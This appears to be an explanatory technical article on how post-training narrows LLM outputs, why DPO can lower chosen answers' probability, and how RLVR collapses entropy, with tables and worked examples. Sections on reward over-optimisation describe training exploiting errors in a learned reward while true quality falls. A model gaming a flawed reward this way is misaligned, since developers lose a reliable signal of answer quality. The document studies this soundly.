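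A common explanation is that the narrowing depends on the direction in which training measures the KL divergence. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), supervised fine-tuning penalises a model for missing any common answer in the data, while reinforcement learning lets it settle on one good answer. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this difference matters mostly for models too simple to match their target distribution. A flexible model can match the target whichever direction is used, so they look for the cause in the target itself.

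### Where variety disappears

The most detailed measurements come from *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (April 2026), a study of Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released versions from every stage of training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras compared 13 versions, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, maths, stories and questions about values. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and removed any reasoning before measuring how much the answers varied.

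The versions form three lines. The Think line learned from about 2.3 million worked answers by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct line learned from about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, with the reasoning removed. Both lines then went through DPO and reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

The table shows the change in average embedding distance at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's distance.

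| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Instruct has 38% less variety than the base model, but its supervised fine-tuning started from the Think model, which had already lost 62%, so this step restored 24 points. Fine-tuning can therefore widen the range of answers when the examples are broader.

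Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the number of sources, and advise developers who want variety to avoid training on only one or two teachers. This explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't isolate the cause, because the two lines also differed in starting point, prompts and style of answer.

DPO reduced variety more in Instruct than in Think, probably because Think already had little variety. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that when a model's answers are already similar, the better and worse answers in a pair are both close to its usual answer, so training on them changes little.

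The 93% for RL-Zero may largely reflect how little the training changed those models. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, they answered 50% to 61% correctly on a single attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. The RL-Zero result therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning can improve a model while keeping its variety. The study also doesn't test GX-Chen and colleagues' argument about the KL penalty, because the reinforcement learning for Think and Instruct had no such penalty.

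Averaged over all tasks, the effective number of different answers among the 16 fell from about 3.4 for the base model to about 1.8 for the final models. The drop varied widely between tasks.

| Task | Base | Think | Instruct | RL-Zero (general rewards) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories (WritingPrompts) | 6.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 6.7 |
| News summaries (XSum) | 5.2 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Questions about values (PRISM) | 4.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 4.2 |
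| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 3.8 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.9 |

The drop in variety may be larger than measured, because Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6. The base model's recommended temperature is 1.0, so the lower setting probably made its answers less varied than usual.

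### More words, fewer ideas

Fine-tuning can make a model's answers more varied in wording but more alike in meaning. On the story task, a length-adjusted count of distinct n-grams rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for Think, while the average embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The same pattern appears in Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model that GX-Chen and colleagues trained with two ordinary reinforcement-learning methods. Its n-gram score rose from 0.41 to about 0.50, while its embedding distance fell from 0.22 to 0.19.

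Part of the rise in n-gram score may reflect less repetition within each answer. The score pools all the text a model writes for a prompt, so a base model that gets stuck in loops scores low even if its stories have different plots. On GSM8K, though, the score fell from 0.45 for the base model to 0.32 for Think.

Karouzos and colleagues used a third measure, which checks whether pairs of answers contradict each other. On PRISM, Think's answers scored about the same as the base model's on this measure, although their embedding distance had fallen by 78%. The answers may still have expressed different positions in similar language, or the model may have been inconsistent.

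They also tested whether the Think models' answers varied less because the models reasoned before answering. They made the models answer directly and report that variety did not recover on any task. Their figures support this for most tasks, but not for summaries. On one set of Reddit posts, the final Think model's embedding distance doubled from 0.16 to 0.32 without reasoning, close to the base model's 0.35. The summaries also became much worse, so some of the recovered variety may have been errors.

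### Fewer errors or fewer good answers?

A model's answers can become less varied just because it makes fewer mistakes. Suppose a base model answers a maths problem 16 times. Nine solutions are correct and use the same method, while the other seven are wrong in different ways. After training, all 16 solutions are correct and use that method. The average distance between solutions has fallen, but the model hasn't lost any useful answers.

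Karouzos and colleagues separated these effects on six tasks with checkable answers. They measured the average distance among all of a model's answers, and then among only the correct ones. Suppose the distance falls from 0.30 to 0.10 among all answers and from 0.20 to 0.10 among the correct ones. The drop of 0.10 among correct answers is real narrowing, and the other 0.10 of the total drop comes from the removal of errors.

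| Task | Share of the drop that was real narrowing |
|---|---|
| Instructions with checkable formats (IFEval) | 83% |
| School and competition maths (three sets) | 57–64% |
| Short Python problems (MBPP) | 38% |
| Short Python problems (HumanEval) | less than 10% |

The low figure for HumanEval may depend on the measure, because an embedding model built for ordinary text can miss differences between programs. Karouzos and colleagues compared the structure of working programs instead. The average distance between correct solutions was 0.53 for Think on HumanEval and 0.89 for the base and RL-Zero models on MBPP. These figures come from different sets of problems, but they suggest that Think had lost some ways of writing a correct program.

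Real narrowing matters most to someone who samples many answers. On HumanEval, Think solved 87.7% of problems with one attempt and Instruct solved 81.2%. With 16 attempts, Instruct solved more, 98.2% to Think's 95.7%. Karouzos and colleagues cite a similar result from Dang and colleagues (2025), who found that supervised fine-tuning on reasoning raised pass@1 but lowered pass@k. Reinforcement learning with checkable answers can have this effect too. *SAGE* (Lee, Kang and Hwang, 2026) reports that it reliably raises pass@1 but often doesn't raise pass@k by a comparable amount, and *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) reports that pass@k frequently falls.

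Variety also helps with majority voting, which takes the most common of several answers. On GSM8K, voting over 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points. Think started at 93% and had little room to improve, so it gained only 0.4 points, though it still finished well ahead of the base model. A fairer comparison is on a set of algebra problems where an RL-Zero model and Think without its reasoning both scored about 49%. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied, and it gained 15 points from voting, compared with 7 for Think.

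### Better stories that are more alike

Stories have no correct answer, so it is harder to tell which variety was worth keeping. Both final models beat the base model in more than 97% of comparisons on the story task, even though the effective number of different stories dropped from 6.9 to 2.6. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all the variety but won only about half their comparisons.

There is a good argument that some narrowing is desirable. A base model's output is more varied partly because it often ignores the prompt, changes the subject or stops making sense. Someone who wants a single story is probably better off with the fine-tuned model.

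However, the judge was another AI model, GPT-4.1-mini, so the result doesn't show that people preferred the stories. Comparing stories in pairs also can't reveal that the model tells nearly the same one every time. A single reader may never notice, but a teacher whose whole class asks for a story would. This repetition does more harm on questions about values, where reasonable people disagree and a model that repeats one view leaves out the others.

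Fine-tuning can reduce variety across answers to different prompts, as well as among repeated answers to one prompt. Karouzos and colleagues cite Kirk and colleagues (2024), who found that RLHF also made a model's answers to different prompts more alike.

### Do different models give the same answers?

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai et al., 2025) compared answers to 100 open-ended requests, taking 50 samples per request from each model. In 79% of model-request pairs, the average similarity between the model's answers was above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Qwen wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

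These similarities are far above the 0.1 to 0.2 that Jiang and colleagues give for randomly paired answers, but those random pairs usually answer different requests. For a better baseline, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, looked at pairs of answers that express different ideas in response to the same request. These pairs typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them were above 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 about two to three times as often, so they were still more similar than this baseline, but by much less than the comparison with random pairs implied.

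Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the answers included a river. But answers about time were among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Without human answers to the same request, we can't tell whether the models' answers vary less than people's. The result also doesn't show that fine-tuning made the models similar to each other. Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared data or training on other models' output could be responsible.

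### Losing the ability to change views

A model that usually gives one view may still give another when a user asks for it. Dierking and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning damages this ability, which they call steerability. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, with each option reflecting one side of a cultural difference, such as individualism versus collectivism. They trained models from three families to prefer one side, using supervised fine-tuning, DPO or RLHF, and then tested them on new questions, including some on topics absent from training.

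With supervised fine-tuning, the models chose the trained side on nearly all the new questions early in the first pass through the data. As training continued, they also became worse at choosing the other side when the prompt explicitly told them to. In DPO and RLHF, a weaker KL penalty made this decline worse. The decline came later when the models answered in their own words, and some could still argue for a view after they had stopped picking it in multiple-choice questions.

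The models had mostly lost the ability to recognise which option matched the requested view. Dierking and colleagues gave the final Llama-3.1 models a little extra training on recognition alone. Recognition and steerability both rose from near zero to over 90%, and the models largely kept their trained preference. The recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, which may account for part of the gain. Commercial models learn from many competing signals rather than a single view, so they probably lose less of these abilities.

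### Restoring variety when sampling

Raising the temperature is the easiest remedy, but it does little once a model has concentrated on one idea. If a choice between two ideas depends on a single token and the model gives one of them a probability of 98%, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 lowers that probability only to 87.5%. The higher temperature also makes unsuitable tokens more likely throughout the text.

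Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling, which adjusts the cutoff for unlikely tokens to the model's confidence, at a temperature of 2. This produced fewer near-identical answers, but 61% of pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that one sampler's failure is weak evidence about other methods, especially since they had earlier analyzed the min-p developers' own data and found no gain in diversity.

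Changing the prompt works better. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings, such as asking the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery. All five increased the spread of the embeddings. The most effective ones reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant. Schaeffer and colleagues also did not establish whether quality suffered.

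Karouzos and colleagues conclude that developers cannot solve the problem at the sampling stage alone. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because they tried removing the reasoning but not rewording the prompts. Rewording takes little enough effort to try first, but it depends on the model's ability to follow the reworded prompts, which one-sided training can weaken.

### Preserving variety during training

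GX-Chen and colleagues propose a small change to the reward, called MARA. It gives a bonus to good answers that the earlier model rarely produced:

new reward = reward of anchor + β × ln(earlier P(anchor)/earlier P(answer))

The anchor is the good answer to which the earlier model gave the highest probability. In the maths example, solution A is the anchor and solution B gets a bonus of 0.1 × ln 15, or 0.27. This bonus exactly offsets A's higher initial probability, so the ideal model gives both solutions equally often. In the test with the numbers 1 and 2, many MARA runs produced a nearly even mix.

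MARA's results were weaker on open-ended requests. It raised the number of functionally different answers from 4.0 for the original chat model to between 4.1 and 4.6, and it scored higher than ordinary reinforcement learning on a separate reward model. But the embedding distance was no better than with ordinary training and still below the original model's. One likely reason is that the formula treats every text as a separate answer, so it can reward ten rewordings of one idea as much as ten different ideas.

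*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* suggests dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome that earned it. This trains the model to produce outcomes in proportion to their rewards. Two outcomes with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 would occur 53% and 47% of the time, instead of the better one displacing the other.

Dierking and colleagues propose that developers specify how often each view should appear and penalise the model for departing from that mix. In their theory, the trained model ends up between the target and what ordinary RLHF would produce. If a model trained with ordinary RLHF would express a minority view 1% of the time and the target is 50%, a compromise halfway between them on a logarithmic scale gives 9%. In two preliminary tests with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the method moved the mix of views closer to the target while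 training still increased a separate reward. However, choosing the target is as much a judgement about values as a technical decision.

Using broader examples is probably the most practical way to reduce narrowing in supervised fine-tuning, because the Instruct data restored so much variety. For reinforcement learning, changing the reward addresses the cause more directly than adjusting the KL penalty, but the evidence so far comes from small models. Neither remedy is worth much effort for tasks with one right answer and only one way to reach it.

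## How can preference training improve its score while answers get worse?

Preference training can go wrong in two main ways. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) lowers its loss by making the better answer more likely relative to the worse one, even if both become less likely overall. Training against a learned reward can raise that reward by exploiting its errors, so the score can keep rising after the answers start to get worse.

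### What the DPO loss measures

People or another AI model mark one answer in each preference pair as chosen and the other as rejected. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a way to learn from such pairs without RLHF's separate reward model. It starts from the earlier formula for the ideal result of RLHF, in which the tuned probability is proportional to the earlier probability times e^(reward/β). Solving for the reward gives

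reward = β ln(tuned probability/earlier probability) + a constant for each prompt

The constant cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's. Putting the difference into the usual loss for a reward model gives the DPO loss:

loss = −ln σ(β × [change in ln P(chosen) − change in ln P(rejected)])

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and each change is measured from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before DPO. Suppose β is 0.1. During training, the chosen answer's log-probability goes from −10 to −12 and the rejected answer's from −11 to −18:

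loss before = −ln σ(0) = 0.693

loss after = −ln σ(0.1 × [−2 − (−7)]) = −ln σ(0.5) = 0.474

The loss has fallen by almost a third, but the chosen answer is now about seven times (e²) less likely. The loss would be the same if the chosen answer had gained 5 nats and the rejected one had not changed.

The loss also doesn't depend on answers outside the data. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a model has the lowest possible loss, shrinking the probabilities of all the rated answers by the same factor and moving the freed probability to any unrated answers leaves the loss unchanged. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple case. One rater prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has rated C. If A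 and B start out equally likely, a model that gives each of them 50% has the lowest loss, but so does one that gives each 0.1% and C 99.8%. RLHF's KL penalty would discourage this shift to C because it covers every answer the model might produce.

### When the chosen answer loses probability

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this problem likelihood displacement, which it defines as a drop in the average log-probability of the chosen answers while the preference loss falls.

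The experiment produced this effect with a single prompt and one-token answers. The prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. Each model was first fine-tuned on the preferred tokens, then trained with DPO on one randomly selected prompt. The table shows the largest drop in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

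| Model | Training preference | Probability of chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", another form of "no" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", other forms of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
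| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "No", "Never", "Maybe", other forms of "sure" |

When the chosen and rejected tokens had opposite meanings, the notable gains in probability went to the chosen word with different capitals or spacing, which is harmless. When the two tokens had similar meanings, some of the probability went to words with the opposite meaning.

### Why similar answers cause trouble

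A language model represents its current context as a vector, or list of numbers, and scores each token by how well the token's own vector matches it. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the context vector in the direction of "No" minus "Never". Both words are negative, so the subtraction can remove most of what they have in common and leave a direction that matches "Yes" better than "No".

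Suppose each vector has two entries, one for negativity and one for plainness. "No" is (1, 0.5), "Never" is (1.2, −0.5) and "Yes" is (−1, 0.5). The training direction is the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never", or (−0.2, 1). Each step in that direction adds 0.3 to the score of "No" and 0.7 to that of "Yes", and subtracts 0.74 from that of "Never". If "No", "Yes" and "Never" start with probabilities of 85%, 10% and 5%, ten steps leave "No" with 13% and "Yes" with 87%. With β = 0.1, the DPO loss falls from 0.693 to 0.303. Real training also changes the token vectors, but this example shows the core of Razin and colleagues' explanation.

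For longer answers, they derived a similarity score called CHES, for centred hidden embedding similarity. If C is the sum of the model's context vectors over the chosen answer and R is the sum over the rejected one,

CHES = C·R − C·C

A higher score should mean more displacement. To test this, models were trained on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a common preference dataset. The chosen answers lost more probability in higher-scoring groups and became more likely in the lowest-scoring group. The number of edits needed to turn one answer in a pair into the other barely predicted these changes.

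### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests, but displacement made the models refuse much less often. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or compliance. Refusals counted as better than compliance, and a reward model chose between answers of the same type. On the training requests, Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates dropped by similar amounts on new requests.

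The models already refused most of these requests, so both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. For these prompts, training therefore lowered the probability of one refusal to favour another, much as it had with "Never" and "No". Training only on pairs in which both answers complied with the request also lowered refusal rates.

Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length, raised refusal rates instead. Adding an ordinary fine-tuning loss on the chosen answers also prevented the drop but raised refusals less. Filtering stopped working once the researchers kept more than about 15% of the pairs, so it requires discarding most of the data. Most of the discarded pairs probably had two refusals or two non-refusals, so a developer might get much of the benefit by requiring one of each in every pair.

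### Displacement is often harmless

Razin and colleagues note that displacement is often benign, since DPO has improved many models' ability to follow instructions. The probability may move to answers that are just as good.

Some displacement is expected. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen answers before DPO, so those answers resemble its own samples. A model gives its own samples at least as high an average log-probability as any other model does, because KL divergence is never negative. Almost any change to the model therefore makes the chosen answers less likely on average. In tests by Rafailov and colleagues, the quality of summaries rose at first as the chosen answers lost probability, and declined only after those answers had lost much more.

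The risk is greater when few answers are acceptable. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO tended to make models worse at maths and reasoning, and notes that such problems have only a few correct responses.

### Where the lost probability goes

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, found that much of the probability taken from rejected answers goes to whatever was already most likely. Pushing down one token raises every other token's logit in proportion to its current probability, so the top token gains most. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and training pushes down the last one. One large step (a step size of 1) changes them to about 0.80, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.002. The rejected token loses less than one percentage point, while the top token gains ten, nearly all from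 the two middle tokens.

Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. It is strongest when the rejected answer is already unlikely, as it often is when people or another model wrote it. In their DPO experiments, the log-probability of the model's top-ranked tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data, while the chosen answers, rejected answers and paraphrases of both became less likely. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this shift toward the top-ranked tokens could also make a model more prone to repetition.

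Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, present a theorem that when a chosen answer loses probability, most of it goes to the model's most probable answer. They tested this with the question "11 × 12 = ?", training on five correct and five incorrect answers but leaving out the model's most probable one. The correct answers became more likely, but so did the omitted answer, which would be harmful if that answer were wrong.

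Squeezing can't explain every case. In the one-token experiments, the chosen token usually started as the most probable and still lost probability. With one-token answers, DPO's upward push on the chosen token also cancels the squeezing, because the direct effect on every other token's score is zero. The shared features of similar words explain these cases better. In longer answers, the contexts differ after the wording diverges, so the upward and downward pushes no longer cancel exactly.

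Kim and colleagues found that a single training step on one pair worked as intended, but a single step on many pairs lowered the probability of many chosen answers. They attribute the drop partly to similarities between answers, which let an update for one pair affect the others. The one-prompt experiments show that the drop can happen without many pairs, at least when training continues for longer.

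### What the remedies cost

Most remedies limit how hard training pushes down the rejected answer. In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) multiply the rejected answer's term in the loss by a fraction below 1. With a fraction of one half, the loss in the worked example would fall to 0.621 instead of 0.474. The researchers show that this method makes chosen answers more likely than DPO does but tends to narrow the gap between chosen and rejected answers. Models of 7 to 8 billion parameters trained this way also scored higher than DPO-trained models on a test of conversation.

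*Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) compares several remedies on a 410-million-parameter model. The paper's own method, Gate-DPO, weakens the downward push only on rejected answers that are already very unlikely. IPO aims for a fixed gap between chosen and rejected answers instead of an ever wider one, and Cal-DPO ties the implied rewards to fixed targets. Extended fine-tuning, proposed by Ren and Sutherland, trains the model on both chosen and rejected answers before DPO, so that the rejected ones are more likely when DPO begins. The table gives changes in log-probability.

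| Method | Gap between chosen and rejected | Chosen answers | Unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| Extended fine-tuning, then DPO | +8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

The methods that protected the chosen answers ended with a much smaller gap between chosen and rejected answers. The smaller gap may not matter much, since at 8.48 nats the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected one's is still about 4,800 times what it was before training. DPO-Shift hardly helped here, perhaps because its effect depends on the fraction and the model.

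In Ren and Sutherland's experiments, extended fine-tuning improved the output even though the chosen answers still lost probability. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT rated the answers from extended fine-tuning better than those from the ordinary method in 69% of comparisons, and Claude did so in 60%. The chosen answers' probability is therefore also an incomplete guide to quality.

Kim and colleagues recommend repeatedly collecting new pairs as the model changes. But the two answers in a new pair can still be too similar, as in the refusal experiment, where the model being trained had written both.

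### When the reward itself is wrong

Likelihood displacement can happen even if every preference label is right, because the loss can fall without good answers becoming more likely. Reward over-optimisation, by contrast, happens because training makes high-scoring answers more likely and the score is a flawed measure of quality.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive, so the researchers used the score from a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the measure of true quality. They trained smaller proxy reward models on pairs of answers labelled with the gold model's choices. They then optimised against the proxies with either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The gold score rose at first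 and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. With constants a and b that depend on the proxy and the method, the gold score followed these curves:

best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b ln d)

For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b), and the gain is gone by d = a/b. If a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, where d² = 6.25 nats, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. Larger proxies and more preference data gave higher peaks. In this set-up, a KL penalty worked like stopping early and did not raise the gold score achievable at a given distance from the original model.

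Random errors alone wouldn't produce such a fall. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same spread, half of any gain in the proxy score is real, so the gold score keeps rising. A decline requires errors that favour worse answers as optimisation continues. For example, a reward model may have learned that longer answers are better, which could be true only up to a point. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the related point that a proxy that is wrong by the same amount for every answer does no harm, because it still ranks them correctly.

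### The same curve without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov and colleagues found a similar rise and fall. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. As the models moved further from the reference model, their win rates rose and then fell, following the curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted for reinforcement learning. With a weak KL constraint, performance often peaked after only a quarter of the training data. The largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

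For models of a given size, neither the training loss nor the accuracy with which a model ranked chosen answers above rejected ones had a clear relationship with the win rate, so the loss was almost no help in predicting the decline. The win rate could have fallen because of biases in the preference data, such as favoring longer summaries, or because the loss does little to constrain unrated answers. The decline remained after correcting for length, so length was not the only cause.

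### How far is it safe to optimise?

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) report newer measurements, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They used each proxy to select the best of n answers to each of 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold score reached at any n.

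The peak gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This formula also fitted well when random noise flipped about a third of the labels. If the gain were exactly proportional to that square root, 500 times as much data would raise it by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well, but under either formula the returns from extra data diminish sharply.

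Their theory gives an upper limit on the gain from M comparisons and a KL divergence of K nats:

gain ≤ s√(2 × min[K, ln(1 + 2pM)])

Here s is the standard deviation of the true reward, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the original model cannot raise the limit, but it can still increase the damage from errors in the proxy. More preference data therefore lets a developer optimise further, but doubling the data adds at most ln 2, or about 0.7 nats, to the useful distance from the original model.

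Retraining the reward model on new feedback also helps, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the gains shrink with each round. In Aouad and colleagues' experiments, the gold score showed where to stop. Developers without a gold score need fresh human ratings or another independent test to find where answer quality peaks, because the proxy score can keep rising after that point.

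## Why does entropy fall in reinforcement learning, and when does that do harm?

Reinforcement learning lowers a model's entropy because it mostly reinforces answers the model is already likely to give. Much of this fall is useful, since it removes wrong answers. The fall does harm when the model stops producing alternatives it could still learn from, or when the reward favours wrong answers.

### Rewards from a checker

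In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model writes several answers to each problem and a program checks them, for example by comparing the final number with a known solution. A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), gives each answer an advantage, its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If six of eight answers are correct, each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. Training then raises the probability of every token in the correct answers and lowers it for tokens in the wrong ones.

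The training program still prints a loss, but its value says little about the model. Apart from a limit on large changes, the form that Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Long-MDR*, use is

loss = −average of [advantage × (new probability of token/old probability of token)]

Before the first update on a batch, the new and old probabilities are the same, so every ratio is 1. The advantages in each group add up to zero, so if every answer counts equally, the loss is zero whether the model solved 5% of the problems or 95%. The slope of the loss still shows which way to change the model, but developers watch the average reward to track progress.

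### Policy entropy

In reinforcement learning, the model's rule for choosing its next token is called its policy. Policy entropy is the entropy of the next-token probabilities, averaged over the tokens of the answers that the model writes. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model with GRPO. Its entropy started at about 0.25 nats, equivalent to choosing among 1.3 equally likely tokens, and fell to almost zero. Most of the fall came in the first 50 steps. (Some papers also use "entropy collapse" for attention weights that concentrate on a few tokens, which is a different problem.)

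### One update, worked out

Suppose a single token decides the answer. Answers A and B are correct and earn a reward of 1, while C is wrong and earns 0. The average reward is 0.70. For simplicity, the advantage here is the reward minus that average. A policy-gradient step of size 1 changes each answer's score by its probability times its advantage. Each new probability is the old one times e^(change in score), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

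| Answer | Probability before | Advantage | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.600 | +0.30 | +0.18 | 0.675 |
| B (correct) | 0.100 | +0.30 | +0.03 | 0.097 |
| C (wrong) | 0.300 | −0.70 | −0.21 | 0.228 |

The average reward rises from 0.70 to 0.77 and entropy falls from 0.90 to 0.83 nats. B becomes slightly less likely, although it is correct and has the same advantage as A. The model produces A six times as often, so the update raises A's score six times as much, and B's smaller increase is not enough to maintain its share of the probability.

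Repeating the step widens the gap. After roughly 55 steps, the average reward is 99%, but B's probability is only about 3%, and A is more than 30 times as likely as B. The ideal solution with a KL penalty would have kept A six times as likely as B.

Entropy can also rise. If only B were correct, the same kind of step would raise B's probability to 0.113 and the entropy to 0.92 nats.

### The covariance account

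*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turned this pattern into a general rule. For ordinary policy gradients, *CE-GPPO* (2025) derives it in this form:

change in entropy ≈ −step size × covariance of [log-probability] and [probability × advantage]

The covariance is positive when the model's more likely choices tend to get larger upward pushes. In the worked example it is 0.057, which predicts that entropy will fall by 0.057 nats. Entropy actually fell by 0.069 nats, because the rule is exact only for very small steps.

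Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed mostly positive in real training runs, so entropy kept falling. *ENVS* (2026) points out that the effect compounds because each update uses samples from a model that the previous update has already narrowed.

They also found a close relation between entropy H and the validation score R in 11 open models:

R = −a e^H + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data. At zero entropy the score would be b − a, which Cui and colleagues treat as a ceiling. A fit to the first 36 steps predicted the scores of the next 200 steps to within about one percentage point. Cui and colleagues also report that entropy fell by 73% in the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, and that 76% of the total improvement came in those steps. The formula also gives 76% for a run whose entropy starts at 0.3 nats and ends near zero.

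Cui and colleagues describe this as trading entropy for performance. However, the fit doesn't show that entropy controls performance, because the same updates change both. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that studies of the link conflict, and treats a direct causal relationship as an open question. The ceiling also applies only when nobody intervenes to control entropy, and models trained with the remedies that Cui and colleagues propose reached higher scores than those trained the ordinary way.

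### Which tokens are responsible

The covariance is a single number for all the possible tokens at one position. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *STARE*, work out the effect of each token separately. For a sampled token with probability p at a position with entropy H,

change in entropy ≈ −step size × advantage × [p(ln p + H) − S]

S is the sum of p²(ln p + H) over all tokens at that position. The term ln p + H is positive for tokens above a certain probability, about 0.50 in the worked example, and negative for rarer ones. Rewarding a probable token or penalising a rare one therefore lowers entropy, and the opposite updates raise it.

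Weighting each effect by how often the model samples the answer gives the following contributions in the worked example.

| Update | Effect on entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| Rewarding A | −0.024 |
| Rewarding B | +0.007 |
| Penalising C | −0.040 |
| Total | −0.057 |

Most of the fall in entropy comes from suppressing the wrong answer, which is what training should do. Rewarding B would preserve variety, but it has little effect because the model rarely samples B.

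Luo and colleagues also prove that these effects would cancel exactly if a token's advantage were unrelated to its probability. They nearly cancel in a long answer, because every token gets the same advantage and most tokens have little bearing on whether the answer is right. The steady fall in entropy is then the small difference between large opposing effects, so a slight change in how training weights the tokens should reverse it. In the example with one token, by contrast, training would have to weight B's update about nine times as heavily to stop the fall.

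Xu and colleagues found the same imbalance, which they call entropy flow. In their GRPO runs, updates that lowered entropy strongly outweighed those that raised it during the first 50 steps. They also showed that entropy can collapse without clipping, which is often blamed for the collapse. Clipping limits how much each batch can change a token's probability. GRPO normally makes several updates per batch, and clipping takes effect as the probabilities drift from their starting values. When they made only one update per batch, there was nothing to clip, yet entropy collapsed just as fast.

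### Changing the clipping or the weights

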